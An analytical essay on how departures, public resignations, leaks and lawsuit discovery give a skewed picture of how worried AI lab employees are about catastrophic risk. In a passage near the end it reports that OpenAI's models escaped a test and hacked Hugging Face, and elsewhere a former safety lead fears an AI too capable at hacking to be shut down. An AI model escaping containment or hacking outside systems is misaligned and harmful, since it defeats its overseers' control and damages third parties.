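Losing 14 people transformed a group of 30 but barely changed the company as a whole. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 employees, 200 of them worried, and all 14 leavers were among the worried. Their leaving would lower the worried share from 20% to 18.9%. If the company then hired 2,000 people, a tenth of them worried, the share would fall to 12.9%. It would still have fallen to 13.3% if the 14 had stayed, so hiring accounts for nearly all of the change in this example.

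Departures could matter more among senior staff, such as Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, because losing a few people can change the balance of a small leadership group. The average employee's views depend mostly on recent recruits. At a company that doubles every year, people who were there three years ago make up at most an eighth of the staff. A researcher who resigned in 2024 is therefore describing the company as it was before most of its present staff joined.

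Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Headcount* (2026), which relies on a news report from 21 March, says OpenAI had 4,500 employees at that time and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI met that target and nobody left, 44% of its staff would have joined in the previous ten months or so. But the headcount given for September was still about 4,500, so either the company had barely grown since March or someone had repeated an old figure. Headcount also doesn't measure turnover, because it stays the same whether a company hires 500 people and loses 500 or hires and loses nobody.

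### Worried people who join and calm people who leave

Some people join a lab because they are worried about AI risk. Goldman notes that OpenAI has employed many AGI safety researchers since its founding, and advertising such jobs in effect recruits worried people. An OpenAI employee who publicised openings on its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, hoped to attract people who really understood the risk from AGI. Kokotajlo doesn't regret joining. He thinks he probably made a positive difference, though he wishes he had left sooner.

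The same reasoning keeps worried people in their jobs. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* observes that staff often expect their company to use its power better than the rival that would replace it. For instance, a successful lab can lobby for good policies or show that a safety measure is cheap. The commenter worries that people at so many companies believe this, since they can't all be right. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has publicly called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee still thinks this work probably does more good than harm, because it gives Anthropic in particular more influence.

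Unworried people leave too, often for reasons unrelated to risk. Gao guesses that very capable people who care mainly about money quit after a few years, either to retire or to raise a lot of money for a start-up. The former employee in Briefly's summary wanted a fresh start and reported no bad experience. Others may find a lab too cautious. Gao attributes much of the antipathy towards safety work to a wider dislike of "safetyism", and an engineer who shares that dislike would have good reason to move to a lab with fewer restrictions. Departures like these leave the remaining staff more worried on average, but the press rarely reports them.

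### Which way the bias runs at each lab

OpenAI resembles the first lab in the table. Gao's account of hiring and Kokotajlo's count suggest that worried people are less likely to join and more likely to leave, so its former staff are probably more worried than its current staff. The size of the gap is unknown, because Kokotajlo's count covers 30 safety researchers and nobody has counted the worried people among the engineers who build OpenAI's products.

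Anthropic probably resembles the second lab, at least in whom it attracts. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and both Leike and Schulman went there when they left OpenAI in 2024. Coxon's comparison of the two companies also supports this. Anthropic's staff are therefore likely to be more worried than AI researchers in general, and a warning from someone leaving Anthropic may be closer to what their colleagues think than a similar warning from someone leaving OpenAI. It is much less clear whether calm people also leave Anthropic faster than worried ones. Neither pattern is a safe assumption for Google DeepMind or Meta, whose parent companies recruit for many other purposes.

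People who move between labs complicate any comparison over time. If someone with a p(doom) of 15% leaves a lab where the average is 8% for one where it is 20%, the average falls at both labs, although nobody has become less worried.

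## Which departing employees speak in public

Most people who leave an AI lab never tell the public why. Outsiders hear a worried former employee's warning only if that person decides to give reasons in public and persuades journalists that those reasons are news.

Very few departing employees appear to speak out about risk. In an online discussion of OpenAI's departures, one participant estimated that around six people had criticised the company's attitude to risk while announcing that they were leaving. If about 100 people left OpenAI over the same period, in line with the earlier estimate of its turnover, about 6% of them spoke out. Both figures are rough, and the true rate could easily be 3% or 10%.

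The same participant had the impression that almost everyone who left in the previous year, apparently meaning safety staff, had announced it with a big public message, and named five people. But Kokotajlo had counted about 14 departures from AGI safety work by August 2024. The participant probably remembered the people who had spoken publicly and overlooked the rest.

### Public departures since 2023

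Journalists often present employees who speak publicly about leaving as part of a single series. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth "notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement" since 2023. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists six researchers who quit, and CNN described a "wave" of staff raising the alarm in February 2026. One of the latest to leave is David Robinson, who gave his reasons in The Atlantic and then in a radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

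The table sorts eight well-known cases by the reason each person gave. "Partly" means the person mainly criticised the company's safety work, which is meant to prevent catastrophe among other harms.

| Person | Left | Role | Stated reason | Catastrophic risk? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | AI pioneer | To speak freely about AI risk | Yes | Lichtenberg |
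| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost trust in the leadership's ability to manage superintelligent systems | Yes | NDTV |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-head of superalignment | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | Partly | Lichtenberg |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety researcher | The culture made thorough safety testing difficult | Partly | NDTV |
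| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | None clearly given | Unclear | CNN |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher | Advertising in ChatGPT | No | CNN |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | The race to self-improving superintelligence | Yes | NDTV |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Safety lead | Safety culture too weak for AI agents | Partly | WBOI |

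Someone counting "safety resignations" could report eight. Only three of them clearly left because of catastrophic risk, or six if the partial cases count.

Hitzig explained why she left in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit," which Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes. Users have told ChatGPT about their medical fears and their relationships, and she argued that a business selling advertisements on top of such confidences would have an incentive to manipulate them. Her complaint is serious, but someone could make it without believing that AI poses any risk of extinction.

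Sharma's letter is harder to classify. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. CNN reported that he did not say why he was leaving. Scripps News took the letter to refer to existential risks from advanced AI, while Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he quit to write and study poetry. The three accounts could all be right, since he could have feared for the world and also wanted to write poems.

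Readers may misunderstand even a departing employee's clear criticism of a lab. A former employee in the online discussion said that distrust of OpenAI's leadership was a significant reason for leaving, and that bad safety policies were not. A newspaper would probably describe both reasons as "safety" concerns, but if the policies had been the reason, this person would have checked what security measures the company had and raised specific objections before leaving.

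The table omits Sutskever because NDTV attributes his resignation to disagreements over safety research but doesn't quote him giving that reason. It also omits people who were fired. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Her objection concerned pornography rather than catastrophic risk. OpenAI and the three researchers it fired around the start of October 2026 disagree about the reason.

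### Why some leavers speak

Strength of belief probably matters most. People who criticise a former employer can lose friends and future jobs, and someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% has less reason to accept that than someone who puts it at 50%.

People who speak out may have become worried only while working at a lab. Robinson, for example, joined OpenAI to build tools that would help people get work done and manage their calendars. By the time he left, he worried most about a system that pursues its own agenda and is too good at hacking for anyone to shut it down. He thinks this danger is still "a little ways out".

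Money can either discourage employees from speaking out or make it easier. Employees who are waiting for shares to vest have a reason to stay, and former employees who still own shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company. But people who have already become rich at a lab can risk making enemies. Coxon is unusual because he was willing to leave Anthropic before his shares vested. Colleagues with the same fears and a mortgage might have waited for their shares or left quietly.

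An employee's next job also affects whether they speak publicly. A researcher who moves to a rival lab, or hopes to raise money from the same investors, has good reason not to criticise their former employer. Coxon was leaving the industry, according to Financial Express, and so had no future AI employer to offend. But Leike criticised OpenAI and then joined its main competitor.

Some organisations also encourage worried employees to speak. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin calls for staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He argues that this works because companies fear losing talent if their employees decide they are working for "the bad guys". An employee who leaves worried can thus find an audience, advice and perhaps a new vocation, while someone who left OpenAI feeling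 fine about it seems to have no equivalent cause to take up.

Confidentiality terms can silence departing employees whether or not they are worried, although Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from voicing his concerns.

### Why the press reports some of them

The sociologist Bryan Wilson described a similar bias in news coverage of new religious movements. Former members who present themselves as victims and offer to "reveal" the group's secrets make better news stories than those who drifted away after a few pleasant years. Wilson thought these self-described victims received perhaps more attention than was warranted.

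Departing employees who speak in public get widely varying amounts of attention. Lichtenberg reports about 1 million views in two days for Sharma's resignation post, 6.1 million for Leike's and over 100 million within days for Coxon's. Coxon was the most junior of the three, and his argument wasn't new. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing. Most Americans had turned against new data centres by September 2026, so the public was receptive to a warning about AI companies.

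He also borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, which leads more of them to repeat it. Both true and false claims can spread this way. Coxon's post reached roughly a hundred times as many people as Sharma's, but it was still one employee's testimony, and a reader who sees it quoted fifty times learns no more about Anthropic's staff than one who reads it once.

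News reports can make a departing employee sound more representative or better informed than they are. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The company had an obvious interest in making him seem less important, but the distinction matters because someone who leads one research team knows that team's work well but knows much less about what the rest of the company thinks.

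### A survey of the people who left quietly

To learn what the quiet leavers think, someone has to find them and ask. Introvigne (1999) did this in *Defectors, Ordinary Leavetakers and Apostates* for the French branch of New Acropolis, a movement that calls itself a school of philosophy and that critics call a cult. French law required the group to keep complete records of membership fees, and the group let his research centre, CESNUR, use them. According to the records, 530 people stopped paying between January 1986 and April 1997.

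Introvigne sent a questionnaire to all 530 leavers. The post office returned 236 questionnaires because the person had moved or for similar reasons. Of the 294 people who presumably received one, 120 (40.8%) replied, which is 22.6% of all leavers.

He sorted the replies into three groups. "Apostates" called New Acropolis a dangerous cult or a source of false ideas, or accused it of brainwashing or fraud. "Defectors" regretted leaving and did not feel the group had put excessive pressure on them. Everyone else was an "ordinary leavetaker".

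| Group | Share of replies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leavetakers | 71.6% | 86 |
| Defectors | 16.7% | 20 |
| Apostates | 11.7% | 14 |

The first share comes from Introvigne's later summary in Bitter Winter, a magazine about religion. When he asked people their main reason for leaving, 65% chose the answer that the experience had been interesting but had lasted long enough. Hostility was even rarer, at 6.9%, among those who said their involvement had been very important to them.

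Introvigne points out that the hostile minority can still make up most of the former members the public sees. Suppose, using invented rates, that half of the 14 apostates spoke in public, compared with one in twenty of the other 106. That would give 7 hostile voices and about 5 others, so 57% of the voices would come from 12% of the leavers. The survey did not measure who had gone public. But the researchers recognised only "a couple" of prominent critics among the 530 names, whereas about 62 of those people would have been hostile if the 11.7% rate held for all of them.

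The low response rate is a serious weakness. With fourteen hostile replies, at least 2.6% of the 530 leavers were hostile, and if all 410 people who didn't reply were hostile too, the share would be 80%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the bias could be in either direction. French opponents of cults regarded CESNUR as an apologist for them, so hostile leavers may have thrown the questionnaire away, or they may have been more eager than others to make their views known. Introvigne suggests that these tendencies might cancel out, but he hasn't shown that they do. A critic on the website mond.at objects that his definitions of the three groups are highly judgmental.

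Introvigne's survey is a reason not to assume that people who leave AI labs quietly agree with those who speak out, even at a controversial organisation. It doesn't estimate how many quiet leavers are worried, because it measured hostility towards the group. An AI researcher might think, like her colleagues, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, yet admire the safety team and leave to have a baby. She would be both worried and an ordinary leavetaker.

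### Ordinary turnover or a signal

Sceptics say that people change jobs all the time. CNN notes that high turnover is normal in Silicon Valley and that senior people often move around in a young industry. In February 2026, two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, resigned within 24 hours, leaving half of the founders in place, and at least five other employees announced that they were going. Their reasons weren't clear, and Musk said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) and other stories about worried researchers mentioned these exits alongside Sharma's and Hitzig's, but the xAI departures are no evidence of what those who left believed about catastrophic risk.

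As a lab grows, more of its former employees will also give public warnings, even if opinion among staff doesn't change. If a tenth of a lab's staff leave each year and 6% of those who leave speak out, a lab of 1,000 people produces six public critics a year and a lab of 5,000 produces thirty. A rising number of warnings from fast-growing companies is therefore weak evidence of rising worry. The share of departing employees who speak out would have to rise to show that worry had risen.

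Normal turnover explains why people leave AI labs, but not why several of them say they left because the technology might kill everyone. People who leave banks and airlines rarely say anything similar about their employers' products. The best argument for treating the departures as a signal of insiders' beliefs is that turnover could not produce such statements unless some employees held that belief.

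The similarity of the reasons departing employees give in public adds less evidence than it first appears. People who leave over pay or a long commute don't write newspaper essays about it, so the public reasons would be similar even if the private ones varied widely.

Leavers can also learn what to say from the same people. Ten of Introvigne's respondents said that an anti-cult organisation had played a part in their decision to leave. Nine of the ten called New Acropolis a dangerous cult, compared with about one in ten of all respondents. Eight respondents in all accused it of brainwashing and, judging by his percentages, all eight were among these ten. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki had argued that it was highly significant when many people independently reported similar disenchantment. Introvigne replied that their accounts might be similar because they had all met the same campaigners.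 He conceded that people who already disliked the group might have sought out its opponents.

The same uncertainty applies to AI researchers who belong to the safety community, read the same forums and take advice from the same advocates. Leike and Saunders both worked on superalignment at OpenAI, so their complaints may reflect one team's experience. Robinson's complaint is more informative because he made a similar charge about OpenAI's safety culture more than two years after Leike, when the company had changed a great deal. He had surely heard of Leike's post, but he was describing what he saw himself. Together, Leike's and Robinson's accounts are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's safety work has had lasting problems. They are much weaker evidence about what share of its staff fear a catastrophe, since neither man claimed to have counted how many do.

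On balance, the number of departures looks ordinary, but the reasons for them seem unusual. We can be confident that some capable, well-informed people at these labs are very worried, but we can't be sure how many.

### Speaking without leaving

Some worried employees complain and stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. If members leave without complaining, others can tell that something is wrong but not what it is.

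Hirschman argued that people complain less when leaving is easy. In his example, the parents who care most about quality move their children from a declining state school to private schools, and the state school loses the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement. AI researchers with several job offers can also leave easily, so if he is right, many worried ones will leave without protesting, and the staff who remain will complain less. Some later studies of workplace disputes support him, finding that workers are more likely to speak up when they have few chances to leave. By that reasoning, unvested shares should keep some worried people at a lab and arguing, but in meetings and internal messages that outsiders can't see.

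People who leave can also prompt those who stay to speak out. Hirschman described this in 1993 after studying East Germany, where the flood of people leaving in 1989 encouraged those who wanted to stay to protest. Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Anthropic, where Coxon's resignation brought out views that his colleagues might otherwise have kept inside the company. Nolan observes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time important staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the warning.

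Complaining is riskier for employees than for customers, because employees depend on the people they criticise. Researchers who applied Hirschman's model to workplaces found that managers may treat complaints as disloyalty, so even loyal employees have reason to keep quiet. In October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had worked on monitoring its models. In The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, Balesni says he believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and a research executive assured staff that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but what the remaining employees think happened matters for estimating insiders' beliefs. If they think their colleagues were fired for speaking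 up, fewer of them will do it, even if OpenAI's account is true.

Formal complaints would undercount worried staff even if every whistle-blower felt safe. Introvigne uses "whistle-blower" in the usual sense of someone who reports wrongdoing to an outside authority such as the police, and he treats the role as rarer than the three in his survey. Thinking that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone isn't evidence of wrongdoing by anyone in particular. A frightened employee who hasn't seen the company break the law has nothing to report to a regulator and can tell only colleagues, journalists and friends.

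### What a leaver is in a position to know

Scholars of religion have argued for decades about whether to believe people who leave religious groups. Wilson thought that former members tend to embellish their grievances to justify themselves. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) describes a 1996 study in which Zablocki tested this. He compared 105 people who had left new religious communities with 176 who still believed and a control group of 109 members of non-religious communes. The leavers' answers were no less consistent than either other group's. This counts against the idea that leavers are unusually unreliable witnesses, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

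A judge has stronger means of checking what former insiders say. Kent and Swanson (2017) examined a 1995 judgment about The Family, a religious group also known as the Children of God. One witness, the founder's granddaughter, was hostile to the group and close to people who wanted to destroy it, so the judge treated her evidence with particular care. Her description of an exorcism was so extreme that he began to doubt it, but he then read what appeared to be the group's own transcript and found that she had understated what happened. He repeatedly caught current members lying. This is only one case, and The Family taught its members that they could lie to protect it, so it isn't evidence that AI companies' employees lie. But it does show that a hostile former insider can be an accurate witness, and that the way to find out is to compare the testimony with documents.

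Much of what former employees say publicly about AI labs can be checked in the same way. Robinson says that OpenAI lacks the redundancy of a commercial airport, where one tired mechanic's mistake does not cause a crash. Test records, incident reports and other employees could confirm or refute that. If he resented the company, that would be a reason to check his claim more carefully, but not to dismiss it.

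Claims about colleagues' beliefs are harder to verify. Saunders said that "a lot of people in OpenAI" thought something dangerous could be three years away. He was in a good position to know what he believed and what his team told him, but no document could confirm how many people he meant. Suppose a leaver has spoken frankly with 30 people at a company of 4,500. That is 0.7% of the staff, and most of them are probably friends or teammates, so the leaver could be badly wrong about the company even if they remember every conversation perfectly.

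Departing employees could make such claims more useful by giving numbers. A reader would learn something definite about one team from a statement like "I asked all 12 people on my team, and 7 put the risk above 10%." A count from a product team, where nobody joined to work on safety, would be especially valuable.

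## How internal documents and messages become public

Outsiders see an internal memo only if somebody wrote it, nobody destroyed it, and somebody with access released it, and worry can influence whether each of these happens. A leaked memo can still seem more trustworthy than an interview, because its author was writing for colleagues and not for the public.

### What people write down

Staff write memos about problems, disputes and decisions. An engineer who thinks a model might be dangerous has a reason to write to her manager, but hardly anyone sends a message to say they are not worried.

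Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees have a p(doom) of at least 10% by 2036, and that each sends five messages a year about the danger. The other 800 each send one message every four years dismissing it. Each year, 1,000 messages would express worry and 200 would dismiss it, so 83% of the messages would express worry although only 20% of the staff are worried. Even if someone leaked these messages at random, they would lead the public to overestimate how many of the staff are worried.

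Companies also pay people to look for faults. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), then Facebook's head of research, defended the company. She said its internal slides highlighted the worst results because it wanted to know what to improve. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to a team at an AI lab whose job is to find how a model could go wrong.

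People who fear a leak write less, or choose messages that erase themselves. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that in 2023, before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, sent the board a memo by "disappearing email" because he worried it would leak. He had also written a memo criticising Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Lawyers for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, did not learn that they could still obtain this second memo until they questioned Sutskever under oath. A judge then ordered him to hand it over, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025).

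Deletion and caution keep both worried and dismissive statements about catastrophic risk out of the record. A frightened researcher may leave out the word "extinction" in case a lawyer someday reads her message aloud. A manager who thinks safety research is a waste of money has just as much reason not to put that in writing. Nobody has measured which kind of statement goes missing more often, so the missing statements don't justify raising or lowering an estimate of insiders' worry.

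### Five routes to the public

| Route | Who chooses | Pool | Usual aim | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak by a dissenter | An employee, then a reporter | Files and chats the employee can open | To expose a danger or misconduct | More worried than the staff |
| Leak by management | An executive or an aide | Almost anything in the company | To test a plan, calm investors or win an internal dispute | Whatever helps the leaker at the time |
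| Accidental exposure | Nobody at first, then whoever finds the files | Whatever was in the exposed folder or email | None at first, then the finder's | Depends on the folder and the finder |
| Court discovery | Opposing lawyers and a judge | Mostly the files of named people, on the subject of the lawsuit | To win the case | Towards conflict and senior people |
| Official publication | The company | Everything it holds | To defend or promote itself | Favourable to the company |

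A dissenter could also leak evidence that insiders are not worried, for instance to show that a lab's leaders exaggerate the danger in public. This probably happens less often, since unworried staff have little reason to risk their jobs.

Outsiders often can't tell a leak by management from a leak by staff. In September 2026, two people who had attended an OpenAI staff meeting told the New York Times, in a story also carried by The Irish Times, that Altman was willing to slow development if rival labs did the same. They may have acted on their own or with his approval. This makes little difference to what the remark reveals about his beliefs. A chief executive who addresses a large staff must expect reporters to hear about it, so his words are closer to a public statement than to a private one.

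A full record of a meeting is better evidence than one remembered remark. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues obtained a transcript of the staff meeting about it. At least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". The leaker didn't select those questions, but the reporters did, and people who speak up in a tense meeting are not a random sample of staff.

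Accidental exposure should distort the evidence least, because nobody picks the files for their content. But what becomes public still depends on where the exposure happens. A company that left its website drafts open to the public would reveal a lot of marketing and very few private doubts, while a misdirected email might reveal a quarrel. The person who finds the files also decides which ones to pass on.

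A company that publishes its own documents has the most to choose from and the most freedom to leave things out. An AI lab that wants regulators to consider it responsible might prefer to publish its staff's fears, so a selection that favours the lab can still look alarming.

### One in three teenage girls

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal files and gave them to reporters in 2021. The Wall Street Journal (2021) used them in an article about Facebook's photo-sharing app, Instagram, and quoted a 2019 slide headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

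The headline figure covers only teenage girls who had already reported trouble with body image, fewer than 150 of them across six countries. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments, explains the method. The researchers asked each Instagram user whether they had gone through any of six difficult experiences, picked at random from a longer list, in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. Users who said yes to at least one then answered further questions about one of their problems, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

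Raychoudhury's reply gave results from the same research for other problems. The table shows how girls who reported each problem described Instagram's effect on it. She didn't state every figure, so some in the last column were calculated by subtracting the other two from the total.

| Problem the girls reported | Better | No impact | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
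| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

On 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls said "better" than "worse". The headline came from the one exception.

It also rested on fewer than 50 girls (32.5% of 150). Even a random sample of 150 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 40%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers did not correct for users who ignored the survey.

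To convert the 32.5% into a share of all girls, we have to multiply it by the share who had trouble with body image. If that share were 40%, for example, the result would be 13%. The Journal's figures on suicide show how much the choice of group can matter. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of all the teenagers in the survey, or roughly 26 out of 2,605. Both ways of counting are correct, but the first makes the problem sound much more common.

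Facebook accused the Journal of misrepresenting the research by leaving out the favourable results. This was partly fair, since the other rows of the table do change the impression the headline gives. Raychoudhury's other complaint, that the Journal had not made clear which girls the figure covered, is weaker, because the Journal had described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues". That description was accurate but easy to miss, and Facebook's own researchers had left the qualification out of their headline.

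Facebook's selection had a similar weakness. In its comments on the slides, the company warned that the survey does not represent Instagram's users and cannot show what Instagram causes. If so, the survey can't show that Instagram either comforts or harms sad teenagers, yet Facebook used the 57% figure in its defence.

The researchers had written for colleagues who knew how they had run the survey. Presenters usually went through such slides with the teams concerned and could explain their limits. When a slide leaks, millions of people see the headline without that explanation. Similarly, a leaked slide saying that half of a lab's researchers expect a catastrophe might be based on answers from twelve people who stayed after a talk on AI risk.

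### A group chat at Anthropic

The leaks that followed Coxon's resignation raise the same question about who is in the group. Isaac and Conger's New York Times report, *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quoted a group chat among Anthropic employees that the newspaper had viewed. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote about Coxon's posts. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing.

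These messages show that at least two employees agreed with Coxon in private conversation with colleagues. That counts against the view that such warnings are only marketing, because marketing has no purpose in a private chat unless the writers expected a leak. The messages don't show how many others agreed, and neither they nor Coxon's sentence gives a probability.

Who "we all" means depends on who was in the chat. If it was a company-wide channel and nobody objected, the message would be evidence that worry was common at Anthropic, or at least that few people cared to deny it. If it was a chat of 60 people who joined because they were worried, "we all" would cover about 1% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The story as The Irish Times printed it doesn't include the chat's size or how people came to join it.

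Two people told the reporters that some AI workers joked about having lost count of the private AI safety chats they belonged to, which suggests that worried staff form their own groups. If the same people belong to many chats, the messages a reporter reads from ten of them could come mostly from the same few dozen employees.

Larger chats are also more likely to leak. If each member has a 1% chance of showing the chat to a reporter, a chat with 10 members has about a 10% chance of leaking and one with 200 members has about an 87% chance. Reporters will therefore tend to see the larger chats, where people may be more guarded, and mostly miss the small ones, where someone might admit to being terrified or to finding the whole subject silly.

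The rest of the story relies on about a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six people said some AI workers were urging their executives to pause development. Nine described meetings of staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many at these meetings agreed that companies were building AI too fast.

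Nine separate sources are good evidence that the meetings took place, and they make it unlikely that the worry is confined to one team or company. But these witnesses are not a sample of the staff, and people who spend an evening discussing a danger mostly believe it is real. Someone could also think development is too fast and have a p(doom) of 1%, since they might want a slower pace to protect jobs or prevent hacking.

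### What discovery selected in Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit can expose documents that neither management nor dissenters would have leaked. In American courts, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early funder, sued the company and its leaders, alleging that they had abandoned its non-profit mission. Sources' *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit* describes thousands of pages of evidence that the court unsealed in January 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI that May.

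The subject of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI determined which documents the lawyers could request. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce documents about Altman's 2023 dismissal because they were relevant to Musk's claims. An engineer's message about whether AI might kill everyone would usually be irrelevant to a dispute over a charity's promises.

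Each side then searches the files of an agreed list of people, whom lawyers call custodians. The list is limited because searching is expensive. In a separate lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Illman (2025) refused to add one more custodian, noting that the plaintiffs already had more than courts normally allow. Because of this limit, lawyers will pick people who made decisions. Sources mentions pre-trial testimony from seven witnesses: Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, former technology chief Mira Murati, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and two former OpenAI board members.

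The trial narrowed the evidence further. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). On the last day of testimony, lawyers argued over a trophy shaped like a donkey's backside. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had helped award it to an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him about AI safety. Musk's lawyer called the trophy irrelevant, and the judge let the jury see only a photograph, as Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup* recounts.

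Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists the ten witnesses the jury heard in the trial's first two weeks. Only one, the policy researcher Rosie Campbell, had worked at OpenAI without being a founder, executive or board member. The others included the head of Musk's family office and two academics.

The exhibits therefore over-represent founders, executives and directors, and the periods when they were in conflict, mainly 2017 and 2023. They include founders' remarks about extinction risk, but most of OpenAI's present staff joined years after the earliest messages and don't appear in them. Later lawsuits can repeat this bias by reusing evidence from the same people. In May 2026, another judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the testimony of Altman, Brockman and Nadella for copyright cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright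 Suits* (2026).

Discovery sometimes reaches ordinary employees. In the New York Times' copyright suit, OpenAI argued that it had no control over its employees' private messages on X, but the judge ordered the production of some of them, SDNY Blog reports. The messages would still have to concern the copyright dispute.

Lawyers also choose which sentences to quote. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private notes and printed longer extracts beside the quotations. Musk's filing said that in 2017 he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but it left out words that change the meaning. In the notes, Musk asks how to turn the non-profit into something that is still essentially philanthropic but "is B-corp or C-corp", both kinds of for-profit company.

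The longer extracts help OpenAI less elsewhere. The filing quoted Brockman as writing that if the founders said they were committed to the non-profit and converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says he was explaining why they should not make such a promise, and that they never made it. The surrounding notes are consistent with this, but they also contain the sentence "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI's extract also has an omission mark, so readers judging the whole entry still have to trust one side or the other about what is missing.

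### Questions to ask of a leaked document

The first thing to find out about any leaked document is who released it and why. A message that embarrasses the person who released it deserves more weight than one that helps them. For example, evidence that OpenAI's founders were sincere would have been more convincing coming from Musk's lawyers than from OpenAI.

A reader also needs to know who could have written the document and how many similar documents there were. Three alarmed messages from a chat with 20 members are stronger evidence of what its members believe than three from a channel with 2,000. But if all 20 work on safety, the messages are weaker evidence about the company as a whole.

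Court records often show which documents people requested and did not get, so anyone reading the exhibits can take those gaps into account. For example, Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that a judge stopped OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy it. A leak leaves no such record, so only the leaker and the reporter know whether the leaker's files also included reassuring memos.

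Finally, leaks differ in how easily the other side can publish a reply. Facebook could publish one, though it was slow to do so. Input reports, citing the Journal's reporter Jeff Horwitz, that the company held back its research until the newspaper gave an hour's notice that it would publish the files itself. Once the slides were public, people with no stake in the dispute could study them, and *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (Fitton, Read and Thompson, 2022) is one such study. A leaked chat is much harder to reply to. An Anthropic engineer who thought the two quoted messages unrepresentative could prove it only by publishing more of her colleagues' private conversations.

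## What silent staff may believe

Most employees of AI labs have never resigned with a warning, and no reporter has published their messages. If an Anthropic engineer says nothing about a leaked chat, outsiders can't tell whether the engineer agrees with it.

### Why people say nothing

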